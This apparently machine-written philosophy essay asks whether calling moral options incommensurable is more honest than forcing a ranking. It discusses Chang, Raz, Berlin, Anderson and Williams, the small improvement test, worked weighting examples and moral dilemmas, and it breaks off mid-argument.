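# Whether it is more honest to declare moral options incommensurable than to force a resolution

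## What it means to call two options incommensurable

In value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good or bad, two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual examples are choosing between a career in law and one in music, comparing works of art, and weighing a duty to a parent against a duty to one's country. People who know both options well often find that they cannot rank one above the other, and that calling them equal also seems wrong.

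People have to choose between such options, and friends, doctors and judges have to advise them or decide for them. An adviser can say that the options cannot be ranked, or she can recommend one and give reasons. Some philosophers think the first response is more truthful. Others reply that somebody will have to choose anyway, so refusing to rank is itself a decision and has drawbacks. A third view is that a person can admit that no ranking exists and still choose. Much of the dispute depends on what "incommensurable" means and which kind of honesty the parties have in mind.

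### Incommensurable, incomparable, incomplete

The word "incommensurable" comes from mathematics. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces it to the Pythagoreans, who noticed that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square whose side is 1. Chang adds that the real numbers provide a scale for both lengths, 1 and √2, so the original example was not a true case of things without a common measure. Aristotle later applied the word to values so different that no single unit, such as money, could measure them both.

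Chang follows Aristotle in calling two values incommensurable when no cardinal scale covers both. A cardinal scale, like that of a yardstick or a thermometer, has a unit that shows how far apart two things are. Incommensurability in this sense is a fairly modest claim, because things without a common unit can still be ranked, as items on a list of priorities are. Someone who says that nobody can put a price on a human life may mean only that life and money have no common unit, in which case saving the life could still be plainly the better option.

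*Incommensurable Values*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a stricter definition, under which the options cannot even be ranked. It follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom it quotes as saying that two things are incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value". This is the sense that matters for choice, since a person who knows which option is better can usually choose without knowing how much better it is.

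"Incomparable" is a still stronger term. Two options are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. A relation is positive, roughly, if it describes how two things stand to each other and not merely how they don't. "X is better than Y" expresses a positive relation, but "X is not better than Y" does not, because it leaves open whether X is worse, equal or something else. If better, worse and equal are the only positive relations, then every incommensurable pair is also incomparable. Chang thinks there is a fourth, which she calls parity. If she is right, some options can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal.

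Authors do not agree on this vocabulary. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Chang distinguishes them, and her "incommensurable" is weaker than his. Two careers that Raz would call incommensurable are, in Chang's terms, either incomparable or on a par. A few writers use "incommensurable" more broadly. James Griffin applied it to "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. Trumping is a way of ranking values, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves it aside.

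All these claims depend on a respect in which the options are compared, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Two careers might be incommensurable with respect to the sense of purpose they give but easy to rank with respect to financial security. The claim that two options are incommensurable is therefore incomplete until the respect is specified, though it is often clear from context. When the respect does not apply to the things at all, comparison fails in a less interesting way, and Chang calls the pair noncomparable. For example, the number four and the colour blue cannot be compared for tastiness, and nobody has to choose between them on that basis.

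Decision theorists commonly work with an axiom that excludes incommensurability from the start. They call it completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. With ≻ for "is better than" and ∼ for "is equally as good as", the axiom reads:

for every A and B, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ∼ B.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, calls two items commensurable exactly when one of these three holds. Completeness is therefore the claim that every pair is commensurable, and a single incommensurable pair refutes it. An ordering with one such pair can still rank everything else. For example, a person who cannot rank law against music may easily rank both above unemployment.

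### The small improvement test

The standard method for showing that two options are incommensurable, and not just tied, uses an example that Raz gave in 1986. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. The test is meant to show that this does not make them equally good.

Call the legal career L and the musical career C. Now improve the legal career slightly, say by a small rise in salary with everything else as before, and call the result L+. The argument runs:

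1. Neither L nor C is better than the other.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than C.
4. If L and C were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than C.
5. So L and C are not equally good, and given step 1 they are incommensurable.

Two ten-pound notes are equally valuable, so adding a penny to one of them settles which to take. If a small rise in one career's salary does not settle the choice between law and music in the same way, then the two careers were not equally valuable before the rise.

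Chang named the Small Improvement Argument, but the argument is older than both the name and Raz's example. A version about what people prefer, rather than what is better, goes back to the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, R. Duncan Luce presented it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed the version about value around the same time as Raz.

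The test works only if the improvement is small. A large improvement can make one option better whether the two were originally equal or incommensurable. For example, a brilliant legal career could be better than a middling musical one, but that would not show that the two original careers were equal. Options can therefore be incommensurable even if a large improvement to one would make it better than the other. Their distinguishing feature is that a small improvement, which would break a tie, does not settle the comparison.

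Step 2 of the test is hard to dispute, and step 4 spells out what "equally good" ordinarily means. Steps 1 and 3 are more open to doubt because they are fairly strong judgements about the careers. If they are true, completeness is false, but the test does not show that they are true. "L+ is not better than C" is a stronger claim than "I can't see that L+ is better than C", and someone who simply did not know which career was better would hesitate both before and after the rise in salary. Several philosophers have built objections on this. Some suspect that a ranking exists and that people lack the knowledge to find it. Others hold that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that one career is better than the other. A person's honest reluctance to rank the careers is therefore weaker evidence for steps 1 and 3 than it seems to that person.

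### Two harder cases

Both options in Raz's example are good. The cases that have made incommensurability a pressing subject in ethics are grimmer, and two of them come up repeatedly.

In *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), a lecture given in Paris in October 1945, Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had asked him for advice during the war. The pupil wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father was inclined to collaborate with the occupiers and had fallen out with his mother, who lived alone with the pupil and, as he knew, lived only for him. He could leave for England and join the Free French Forces, or stay and help her to live. Staying would certainly help her, but leaving might do nothing for his country, because he could get stuck in a camp in Spain on the way or spend the war in England filling in forms.

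Sartre thought that none of the sources of guidance available to the student could settle his choice. Christian teaching requires him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but doesn't specify whether his neighbour is his mother or the patriot, or which road is harder. Kant's ethics forbids treating a person merely as a means, and on Sartre's reading the student risks doing that to the fighters if he stays and to his mother if he goes. The student proposed to stay if he loved his mother enough, but Sartre held that only staying could show how much he loved her, so the feeling could not guide the choice. If he asked a priest for advice, he would already have picked the answer by picking a priest of the resistance or a priest who collaborated. Sartre's reply was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

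Sartre's story is an imperfect example of incommensurability because it mixes a conflict of values with a good deal of uncertainty about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* notes that some readers think the student's dilemma comes entirely from this uncertainty. On their view, he ought to go if he knew that he would make a difference to the war, and stay if he knew that he would make none. For the conflict to be about values alone, he would have to know how each choice would turn out and still be unable to rank them. Many people find that easy to imagine, but it isn't the case Sartre described.

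The other case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. Sophie arrives at a Nazi concentration camp with her two children. A guard tells her that one will live and the other die, and that she must choose which. If she refuses, the guards will kill both.

Sophie has the same reason to save each child, apparently with the same force, so her choice involves no clash between different kinds of value. Sinnott-Armstrong calls such conflicts symmetrical. Sartre's case is not symmetrical, because different values support its two options. The symmetry makes it doubtful that Sophie's options are incommensurable, since they may be equally bad. The small improvement test is one way to examine this. Suppose Sophie learned that one child had a very slightly better chance of surviving the camp. If the two choices had been exactly equal, saving that child would now be better. Some people will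 accept this conclusion and others will reject it, and the story alone does not show who is right.

Sophie clearly faces a tragic choice, meaning one in which every available option involves a serious moral wrong or loss. Her choice would be tragic even if her options were exactly equal, so tragedy does not require incommensurability. Nor does incommensurability require tragedy, since the lawyer and clarinettist case is incommensurable if anything is, and nothing about it is tragic. Whether Sophie has something to answer for or rightly regret afterwards, which philosophers call a moral remainder, is a separate question. Even if she cannot rank the options of naming one child or the other, she can rank her third option, refusing the guard, below both, because it means losing both children, which is worse than losing either.

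### Four things an adviser might be doing

People who say that a choice "has no answer" can be doing quite different things. Sartre's student makes a convenient client.

| Act | What the adviser says or does | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting that no ranking exists | "Neither course is better, and they are not equally good." | One course is better, or they are equal |
| Saying that one does not know the ranking | "I can't tell which is better." | She can tell |
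| Declining to recommend | She describes both courses and stops there | Nothing, since she has made no claim |
| Declining to act | Asked to arrange his passage or find him work at home, she does neither | Nothing, since she has made no claim |

To declare two options incommensurable is to assert that no ranking of them exists, which is in its way as bold a claim about the options as saying that the student should go. An adviser who says "I can't tell which is better" has not made that claim. She is describing her own knowledge, and a perfectly good ranking may exist that she has missed. People very easily go from admitting that they can't tell to declaring that there is no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas warns that not knowing which of two conflicting obligations prevails does not show that neither does.

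Declining to recommend implies neither of these. A counsellor may have a firm opinion about what her client should do and keep it to herself because the decision is his. An adviser who believes that no ranking exists might still recommend one course, perhaps because her client needs to leave tonight or not at all. Moral theories can also have what the philosopher Thomas Hill calls "gaps", where they have no way, even in principle, of determining what someone should do. Such a gap doesn't show that the options are incommensurable, because the theory may just be a poor one.

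Declining to act is different from all of these. Sophie could believe that neither child's life ranks above the other's, and even state this to the guard. But if she then refused to name a child, her refusal would be an act, and both children would die because of it. Sartre told his student that no general rule of morality could show him what to do, and declined to recommend either course, but he did not suggest that the student could avoid choosing.

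### Manufactured resolutions, and three standards of honesty

The opposite temptation is to produce an answer where the reasons do not supply one. Suppose an adviser scores the student's options out of ten, with invented numbers. Staying gets 8 for what it does for his mother and 2 for what it does for France; going gets 1 and 7. She gives the mother a weight w and the country a weight of 1 − w, so the totals are:

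staying: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

going: 1w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 6w

With w at 0.6, staying wins by 5.6 to 3.4. With w at 0.4, going wins by 4.6 to 4.4. The answer changes at w = 5/12, or about 0.42, so whether the verdict is justified depends on how w was chosen. If 0.4 and 0.6 are both reasonable and neither is required, each is a permissible weighting, meaning a way of trading one value against another that a sensible person may adopt but does not have to. An adviser who picks 0.6 because she needs some number, and then tells the student that staying is better, has given him a manufactured resolution, meaning a verdict fixed by a weighting or rule that the reasons do not support, but presented as if they did.

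Both halves of the definition are needed. If every permissible weighting had been between 0.5 and 0.7, staying would have won on all of them, and the reasons would have supported the verdict without fixing the exact weight. A weighting that someone adopts openly is not a manufactured resolution either. Chang notes that Aristotle denied that money measures the value of everything, but hinted that a stipulated unit of currency might do well enough for "practical purposes". Someone who trades on those terms knows that people agreed on the unit rather than discovered it. The adviser could have been just as open by saying that she had picked 0.6 herself and that at 0.4 the answer would have been to go.

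She could speak honestly in at least three senses, and disputes about incommensurability often shift between them unnoticed. Her statement could be true, it could be no more confident than the evidence allows, or it could avoid misleading anyone about where her verdict came from. Truth is a slightly odd standard of honesty, because a sincere person who gets something wrong is mistaken, not lying. But people do call a description honest when it fits the facts, and the argument that a forced ranking misdescribes the options relies on that use. The third standard is close to a complaint of Sartre's, who thought that a man who blames his choice on his passions, or on a doctrine he says left him no alternative, deceives himself about who made the choice.

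A declaration of incommensurability can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose the student's two courses really are incommensurable, and his adviser tells him, "Neither is better and they aren't equal. I'm certain of it, because I spent the whole evening trying to rank them and couldn't." Her claim about the options is true, and she is candid about how she reached it. But she is far too sure of herself, because she could also have spent the evening that way if there were a ranking and she had missed it. It would have been more honest to say, "I couldn't rank them, and I suspect that nobody could."

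## The argument that a ranking would be false

Suppose that the two courses open to Sartre's student really are incommensurable. An adviser who tells him that staying is better has then told him something untrue, however good her intentions. The main case for declaring options incommensurable instead of ranking them rests on this thought. In steps, it runs:

1. For some pairs of options, neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.
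2. To give the verdict that one option is better, or that the two are equally good, is to assert that this relation holds between them.
3. If the options are a pair of the kind described in step 1, no such relation holds.
4. So any such verdict about them is false, and a declaration that they are incommensurable is true.

The conclusion follows from the steps, so a critic has to reject step 1 or step 2. Most of the literature concerns step 1, since some philosophers deny that any such pairs exist. Step 2 limits the argument a good deal, although it looks like a harmless remark about the meaning of words, because a person can give advice such as "Stay with your mother" without asserting that staying is better.

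### Berlin's pluralism

The best-known defence of step 1 is *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the inaugural lecture that the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin gave at Oxford in 1958. The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library calls it his most discussed and most contested text. In its last part, Berlin attacks the old belief that all the things people rightly value must in the end be compatible, so that there is a final solution in which nobody has to give up one for another. He held this belief responsible, more than any other, for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great ideals. He also thought that ordinary experience did not support it. Justice can conflict with generosity, and loyalty to the public with loyalty to one's friends, and no society can have both full equality and unlimited liberty. People face "choices between ends equally ultimate", and whichever end they pursue, they sacrifice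 some of another.

Berlin concluded that pluralism, the view that there are many ultimate values, is "truer" and more humane than its rivals. He called it truer because human goals are "many, not all of them commensurable". He argued that assuming one scale can grade all values would "falsify our knowledge that men are free agents" and treat a moral decision as something a slide rule could in principle work out.

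This passage conflates incompatibility with incommensurability. Values are incompatible when nobody can have all of both, but that does not make them incommensurable. A family that can't afford both a holiday and a new boiler has incompatible aims, but may know that the boiler matters more. Berlin's examples show incompatibility, while he mostly just asserts incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pluralism alone does not entail incommensurability, because two options can serve different values and still be ranked. Berlin himself ranked some such options, defending compulsory schooling on the ground that ignorance is worse than the restraint needed to prevent it. His claim is therefore best read literally, as saying that some conflicts between ultimate values have no ranking and others do.

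Berlin's appeal to free agency is weaker than it sounds, because someone who knows which option is best can still take another, so a ranking would not make anyone less free. He argues more convincingly that people value the freedom to choose because no arrangement of society could spare them from choosing between ultimate ends. That explains why choice would matter if values were incommensurable, but it doesn't show that they are.

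Berlin gave the argument stronger support in another essay, *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, where he wrote that when two values clash within one person, it does not follow that one must be true and the other false. A judge, for example, can care about both strict justice and mercy. If Berlin is right, she cannot get an easy ranking by deciding that mercy was never a real value.

### Liberty and equality in numbers

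An invented case shows what a gap in the ranking would look like. A town has to choose between two ways of allocating school places. Policy A lets parents choose schools, and scores 8 for liberty and 3 for equality. Policy B uses a lottery, and scores 4 for liberty and 7 for equality. If w is the weight on liberty and 1 − w the weight on equality, the totals are:

A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B: 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w

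Suppose any w from 0.4 to 0.6 is a permissible weighting. The table also includes A+, an improved version of A with 0.2 added to both scores.

| Weight on liberty | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

B wins at a weight of 0.4 and A wins at 0.6. We need a rule to determine from these totals which policy is better. A natural one is that a policy is better overall only if it wins on every permissible weighting. This fits Rabinowicz's proposal that one thing is better than another when reason requires people to prefer it. By that rule, neither policy is better. They are not equally good either, because they tie only at 0.5, and nothing makes 0.5 the correct weight.

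The small improvement test gives the same result. A+ scores 0.2 more than A at every weight, so it is better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But it isn't, because B still beats A+ by 5.8 to 5.2 at a weight of 0.4. Improving A by more than 0.8 on both scores would make it better than B, because it would then be ahead even at 0.4.

A+ wins at every weight above 0.475, which is most of the range, but the town can't conclude from this that A+ is probably better. The weights are not guesses about a hidden correct weight, with some more likely than others, so the share of them that favours A+ is no evidence of how likely A+ is to be better.

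Not every conflict between liberty and equality has this structure. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Martijn Boot argues that values without a common scale produce options that people cannot rank only when two conditions are also met. Neither value is definitely more important than the other, and the differences between the options are significant. The school example meets both conditions, and changing its numbers shows why each matters. If only weights on liberty above 0.5 were permissible, A would win on all of them. If B scored only 3.2 for equality, a trivial lead over A's 3, A would also win throughout the original range, by 5.0 to 3.52 even with a weight of 0.4 on liberty. In either case the town could truthfully call A better, although liberty and equality would still have no common unit.

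Boot would think this example too tidy, however, because on his view no amount of one incommensurable value is even roughly equivalent to any amount of the other, so the values have no determinate weights. In his main case, a budget covers an expensive new treatment for only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the 1,000 have a serious form of the disease and would each gain one quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to a year of life in full health. The others have a milder form and would each gain two. Treating the milder cases produces twice the benefit, but treating the serious ones meets the greater need. The benefit is measured in life years, but the case provides no way to convert need into the same unit.

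Amartya Sen, whom Boot quotes, finds all this unremarkable, because deciding need not be a problem "when our priorities or weights over these values are clear enough". That is true, but the two sides of the school dispute disagree about the weights. Step 1 requires only that there be permissible weights on both sides of the point where the verdict changes, which is 0.5 in the school case. It does not require Boot's strong claim that there are no weights. An opponent will say that one weight is correct and the town hasn't found it yet, and the arithmetic does not refute this.

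### Raz on money and companionship

Joseph Raz supported step 1 differently in chapter 13 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that for certain goods, such as friendship and marriage, incommensurability with money is part of what they are. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability.

Raz gives the example of being offered a significant sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and be indignant at being asked. Yet many of them would take a better-paid job that kept them away from people they love, and nobody would be indignant about that. Raz argues that work and companionship are both parts of a life, which people may balance in their own ways, whereas taking money for one's absence symbolises that companionship has a price.

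Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs the next part of the argument as a process of elimination. The refusal must express some belief about how companionship and money compare. It cannot be that companionship is worse or that the two are equally good, because neither belief would show special regard for companionship. Nor can it be that companionship is better, because then people should be happy to buy it, yet they are as reluctant to pay for a friend as to sell one. The remaining possibility is that people believe the two are incommensurable. Raz concluded that a person must hold this belief to be capable of such relationships.

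Chang, who takes friendship as her example, thinks the argument fails for several reasons. Someone who judges that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar has ranked friendship above a sum of money, but it would be absurd to conclude that she can't be Eve's friend. People can also come to believe or disbelieve in incommensurability by doing philosophy, and it seems odd that this could end their friendships. Incommensurability is also symmetrical. If friendship is incommensurable with money, then money is incommensurable with friendship, so the belief alone cannot express a higher regard for friendship. Chang suspects that people hear "incomparable" in its looser sense, as when a critic calls a pianist incomparable to mean he is far better than the rest. Calling friendship incomparable in that sense honours it by ranking it above money.

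The elimination also leaves out a possibility that Raz himself raised. People might rank avoiding a naked exchange first, having the friendship second, and having the money third. They would then refuse both to sell friends and to buy them, while still thinking friendship better than money. Raz accepted that this ranking fits how people choose but denied that it captures what they value. He argued that if they thought friendship better, they would have to condemn those who pursue money instead as acting against reason, and most people don't. Chang replies that those who pursue money instead are sometimes making a mistake. She argues that someone who has the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries, and who is equally likely to get either, ought to pursue friends.

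These objections do not affect the examples of the lawyer and the clarinettist, since the small improvement test does not depend on what friends must believe. Another of Chang's objections bears more directly on whether a ranking would be false. For Raz, social conventions settle what friendship is and what it demands, so friendship and money are incommensurable only for people who take part in friendship. He writes that those who say that money matters more to them than friends are "neither mistaken nor do they commit a wrong"; they are just incapable of having friends. The same two goods can then be incommensurable for one person and comparable for another, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to say who is right. Chang calls this "a mere shadow" of incommensurability as philosophers usually understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how much of a problem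 this relativity is.

Anyone who wants to use Raz's account to show that rankings are untrue faces a considerable problem. On this account, a husband who announces that a month with his wife is worth less than £50,000 has shown that he is incapable of companionship with her. But if he accepts that he is incapable of it, he has made no mistake about value. What he did wrong looks more like disloyalty than falsehood. Raz's account is even in some tension with honesty, because if friendship requires a belief, friends could hold it out of loyalty, whatever the evidence. Chang raises a version of this worry at the start of her paper, asking why being a friend should involve acting and feeling in ways that might conflict with the truth.

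### Anderson on comparisons without a purpose

In 1997, Elizabeth Anderson argued that friendship and money are incommensurable for everyone, not only for people who pursue friendship. She started from a pragmatic theory of value, on which calling something good means roughly that it is rational to value it. On this theory, judgements about value get their truth from guiding what people do and feel. If comparing the overall value of two goods would serve no practical purpose, the claim that one is better has no truth value, and the goods are incommensurable. She called this the "no good reasons principle".

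Anderson described three ways a comparison can be pointless. It may be boring or silly, as ranking every work of art in the world would be. It may get in the way of whims and moods that people have reason to indulge, for instance on a free Sunday afternoon. Or the goods may play such different parts in deliberation that comparing them makes no sense. For example, someone may be able to save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thought that she should ask what she owes her mother and what she owes her friend, and that she has no need to rank them.

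Chang replies that comparisons that seem silly in the abstract can matter to somebody with a decision to make. The judge of a youth art competition may have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti, and a funding committee may have to compare a Bach concerto with a Picasso. If every comparison could be useful to someone, the principle never yields a case of incommensurability. Chang also argues that a diner who can reasonably pick her dessert on a whim may still have reason to compare the desserts, perhaps for their nutritional content. In the case of the mother and the friend, Chang thinks Anderson has confused comparing things with measuring them in a common unit, or with trying to produce as much value as possible. We can see that a good friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum without using a unit of value.

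The reply about silly comparisons is the most damaging one here, because advisers, courts and committees deal with cases where someone has to choose, and in those cases a comparison nearly always has a point. Anderson's principle is therefore least likely to apply where people most want to know whether a verdict would be true. Her remarks about mothers and friends hold up better, since people can often work out what to do by asking what they owe, without ranking anything.

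Even if Anderson's principle is sound, it supports a different conclusion from the one in step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "constitutive indeterminacy" would be a better name for her view, since she holds that it is neither true nor false that one good is better. A verdict that one is better would then fail to be true without being false, which is still a fault in something an adviser presents as fact. But a declaration that neither is better would have the same fault, because on the usual understanding of "not", if "A is better than B" is neither true nor false, then so is "A is not better than B". An adviser who accepts Anderson's view should therefore not tell a client that neither option is better. She could make the different claim that the question of which is better has no answer.

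The distinction between false and not true matters for Boot too. He counts two options as incompletely comparable when, judged impartially, it is not true that either is better or that they are roughly equal. He allows that this might mean only that impartial reasoning cannot determine the ranking, though he finds it plausible that no ranking is true. He adds that the practical implications are the same either way. That may be so for someone deciding what to do, but not for someone deciding what to say, because a ranking that reason cannot determine might still be true. A verdict would then be unsupported, but nobody could know that it was false.

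In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Mark Reiff rejects the question that all these writers are trying to answer. On his view, incommensurability is a presupposition rather than a theory about value, and people are free to adopt it or not depending on the conception of morality they want to embrace. If he is right, step 1 is only a starting point. A pluralist could still tell another pluralist that a ranking contradicts what they both assume, but she could not show that an opponent who assumes the opposite is saying something false.

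### Findings and choices

Even if we grant step 1, so that the two school policies are incommensurable, we still have to ask which statements about them would be false. Suppose a consultant tells the town that A is better because it scores 5.60 and B scores 5.44. She doesn't mention that she used a weight of 0.52. Her arithmetic is correct, and the weight is permissible and looks moderate because it is close to the middle of the range. But with a weight of 0.48, B would have won by the same margin, 5.56 to 5.40. The town takes the two decimal places as a sign of careful measurement, when the result depended on choosing 0.52 over 0.48 and there is no reason to prefer either weight.

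This is a manufactured resolution. "A is better" is false, by step 1, and the report also misleads the town about where the verdict came from. If the consultant had left out the word "better" and printed only the two totals, she would have asserted nothing false, but readers would still have drawn the false conclusion.

Now suppose she writes instead: "I gave liberty a weight of 0.52. Anything from 0.4 to 0.6 would have been reasonable, and below 0.5 the lottery wins. On my weighting I recommend A." Each of these sentences can be true even though the policies are incommensurable. She recommends A without asserting that A is better, so step 2 does not apply to her, and neither does the conclusion. The falsity argument therefore counts only against verdicts presented as findings about which option is better. It gives no reason to think that choosing openly without a ranking is dishonest, or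 that someone who cannot truthfully rank two options should refuse to pick one.

Berlin seems to have seen this. He thought people do in the end choose between ultimate values, and he denied that this leads to scepticism. He quoted with approval a writer who said the mark of a civilised person is to recognise that his convictions have only relative validity and "yet stand for them unflinchingly".

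In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri (2026) applies Berlin's argument to artificial intelligence. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so puts all outcomes in a single order. If some values are incommensurable, no such order is correct, and Spizzirri holds that better data would not help because "there is no right weighting to know". Engineers can avoid the single order by keeping a Pareto frontier, the set of options for which any alternative that is better on one value is worse on another. Both school policies would be on it. But the system still has to act, and Spizzirri argues that it must then break the tie arbitrarily, ask a human, or use an implicit weighting, which he describes as "smuggling commensuration back in".

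Whether a system's choice hides a value judgment depends on what its developer claims. If the system selects A, its choice matches what a weight above 0.5 would have produced, but that doesn't mean A is better or that anyone has said so. The charge of hiding a judgment is fair if the developer tells users that the choice simply reflects human values, since those values would have supported B just as well, but not if the developer says who picked the weight and what would have happened under another one. Even without a single right weighting, some weightings are wrong. In the school example, a weight of 0.9 on liberty is outside the permissible range, so using it would be an ordinary mistake.

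Spizzirri's complaint that tie-breaking is arbitrary is harder to answer, and Boot makes a similar complaint about public decisions. He thinks that without determinate weights, no resolution of such a conflict can be impartial and fully justified. The consultant's candid report answers the charge of falsehood, but it gives the families who would have done better under the lottery no reason why the weight had to be 0.52 rather than 0.48, and on Boot's view no such reason exists.

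## The argument that a correct choice can still leave a wrong behind

The families who would have done better under the school lottery might have a complaint even if the town was right to reject the lottery. They could say that the town owed their children a fair chance at a good school and did not provide it. If they are right, a correct choice can still wrong somebody and leave a moral remainder, such as a duty to apologise or make amends.

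The possibility that a correct choice leaves a wrong behind matters for honesty even when the options can be ranked. An adviser who tells Sartre's student to join the Free French may leave him thinking that his duty to his mother has lapsed. If it hasn't, her advice could be sound and still mislead him about what he owes. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), later reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that such duties can persist. The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a similar view in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980).

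### Williams on duties that outlast a decision

Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. Suppose a man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. The beliefs don't contradict each other, but no Conservative became a minister that month, so they can't both be true. Once the man learns this and decides which belief is false, he no longer holds it.

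Desires are different. Williams imagined a thirsty, lazy man who is sitting comfortably while his drinks are somewhere else. He wants a drink and wants to stay in his chair, and finding that he can't do both weakens neither desire. If he stays, he hasn't discovered that he was mistaken to want the drink. The desire may return later, or return as regret if he can no longer satisfy it.

Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who acts on one of two obligations need not conclude that the other was an illusion, and he may still feel its force as regret or a need to make amends. Williams complained that many ethical theories discard the "ought" on which a person did not act. He admitted that he had been unclear about regret, but he defended bringing emotions into the subject because he thought that what a man feels in such circumstances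 has a good deal to do with whether he is admirable.

One of Williams's examples is Agamemnon, who commands the Greek expedition against Troy in a play by Aeschylus. A goddess is holding up his fleet, and a seer tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter to satisfy the goddess. It seems that he both ought and ought not to kill his daughter, which sounds like a contradiction. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, explains how Williams redescribed the case. Agamemnon ought to further the expedition, and he ought to refrain from killing his daughter. It is logically possible to do both, and he could have done so if the goddess had let the ships sail.

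### How two obligations produce a contradiction

Even after the redescription, a contradiction follows if we add two widely accepted principles. Let A be furthering the expedition and B be refraining from the killing.

1. Agamemnon ought to do A.
2. Agamemnon ought to do B.
3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. If he ought to do A and ought to do B, then he ought to do both A and B.
5. If he ought to do something, then he can do it.
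6. So he ought to do both A and B (from 1, 2 and 4).
7. But it is not the case that he ought to do both A and B (from 3 and 5).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines must be false. Line 4 is the agglomeration principle, and line 5 is usually stated as "ought implies can". Opponents of moral dilemmas, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, keep both principles and conclude that no situation fits lines 1 to 3. Others, including E. J. Lemmon, treat dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can".

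Williams kept "ought implies can" and gave up agglomeration. He observed that someone in a conflict thinks that he ought to do each of two things, not that he ought to do both, and he can do each of them separately. Line 6 therefore attributes to Agamemnon an impossible duty that he would not recognise as his.

Beirlaen agrees that agglomeration fails in conflicts but thinks Williams went too far in dropping it altogether. He borrows a case from the logician John Horty. By law, Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. Everyone would conclude that Smith ought to perform alternative service, but to derive this in standard logic we must first combine his two duties into one. Beirlaen suggests combining duties only when the person can fulfil both, which allows the inference in Smith's case without combining Agamemnon's conflicting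 duties.

This gives the right answers, but it was designed to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas points out that supporters of dilemmas need a reason besides the dilemmas themselves to doubt a principle. Otherwise, the two sides are at a standoff. Smith's case is a good reason to keep agglomeration for compatible duties, but it isn't an independent reason to drop it for incompatible ones.

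A second route to contradiction does not use agglomeration. It relies on the principle that if doing one thing brings about another, and the first is obligatory, then so is the second. As things are, if Agamemnon spares his daughter, he does not further the expedition. So if he ought to spare her, he ought not to further the expedition, although by line 1 he ought to. The same act is then both obligatory and forbidden, which nearly everyone regards as impossible. According to the encyclopedia, this argument is harder to resist than the more famous one. A common response is to reject the principle it relies on. Beirlaen's version covers only what follows by logic. Agamemnon's duties are incompatible because of a goddess, not logic, so the second argument fails on that version.

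Marcus asked whether a moral code that produces such conflicts must be inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if, in some possible world, people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Greenspan (1983) explains her view with the example of a doctor who has two patients equally in need of his attention. His code requires him to save each of them, and he cannot save both, so the conflict doesn't come from ignorance about which one to save. But the code is consistent, because he could have obeyed it in full if the patients had fallen ill on different days.

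Consistency in this sense doesn't help the doctor much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him, in effect, to a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences but must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. It doesn't help her to know that clients never lie in some possible world. Marcus's definition answers the objection that a code with dilemmas is incoherent, but leaves open the more practical objection that people can't use it to decide what to do.

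### Whether guilt is evidence of wrongdoing

Williams and Marcus needed a separate reason for thinking that dilemmas exist, because the logic establishes only what a believer in them has to give up. They appealed to how people feel after choosing. Sartre's student will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother if he joins the Free French, or about abandoning the fight if he stays, and the guilt seems equally appropriate in either case. Guilt is appropriate only when a person has done something wrong, so the student does something wrong whichever he chooses.

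*Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell 1978) objects that this argument is circular, and Conee later made the same objection. Guilt involves a belief that one has done wrong, whereas regret does not. Edmund Santurri gives the example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg with too little anaesthetic. She will regret the pain intensely, but she has no reason to think that she acted wrongly. Both sides agree that the student should feel bad, but to insist that he should feel guilt, and not just strong regret, is to assume that he did wrong.

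I think this objection succeeds against the argument as stated. But ordinary regret seems too thin for some cases.

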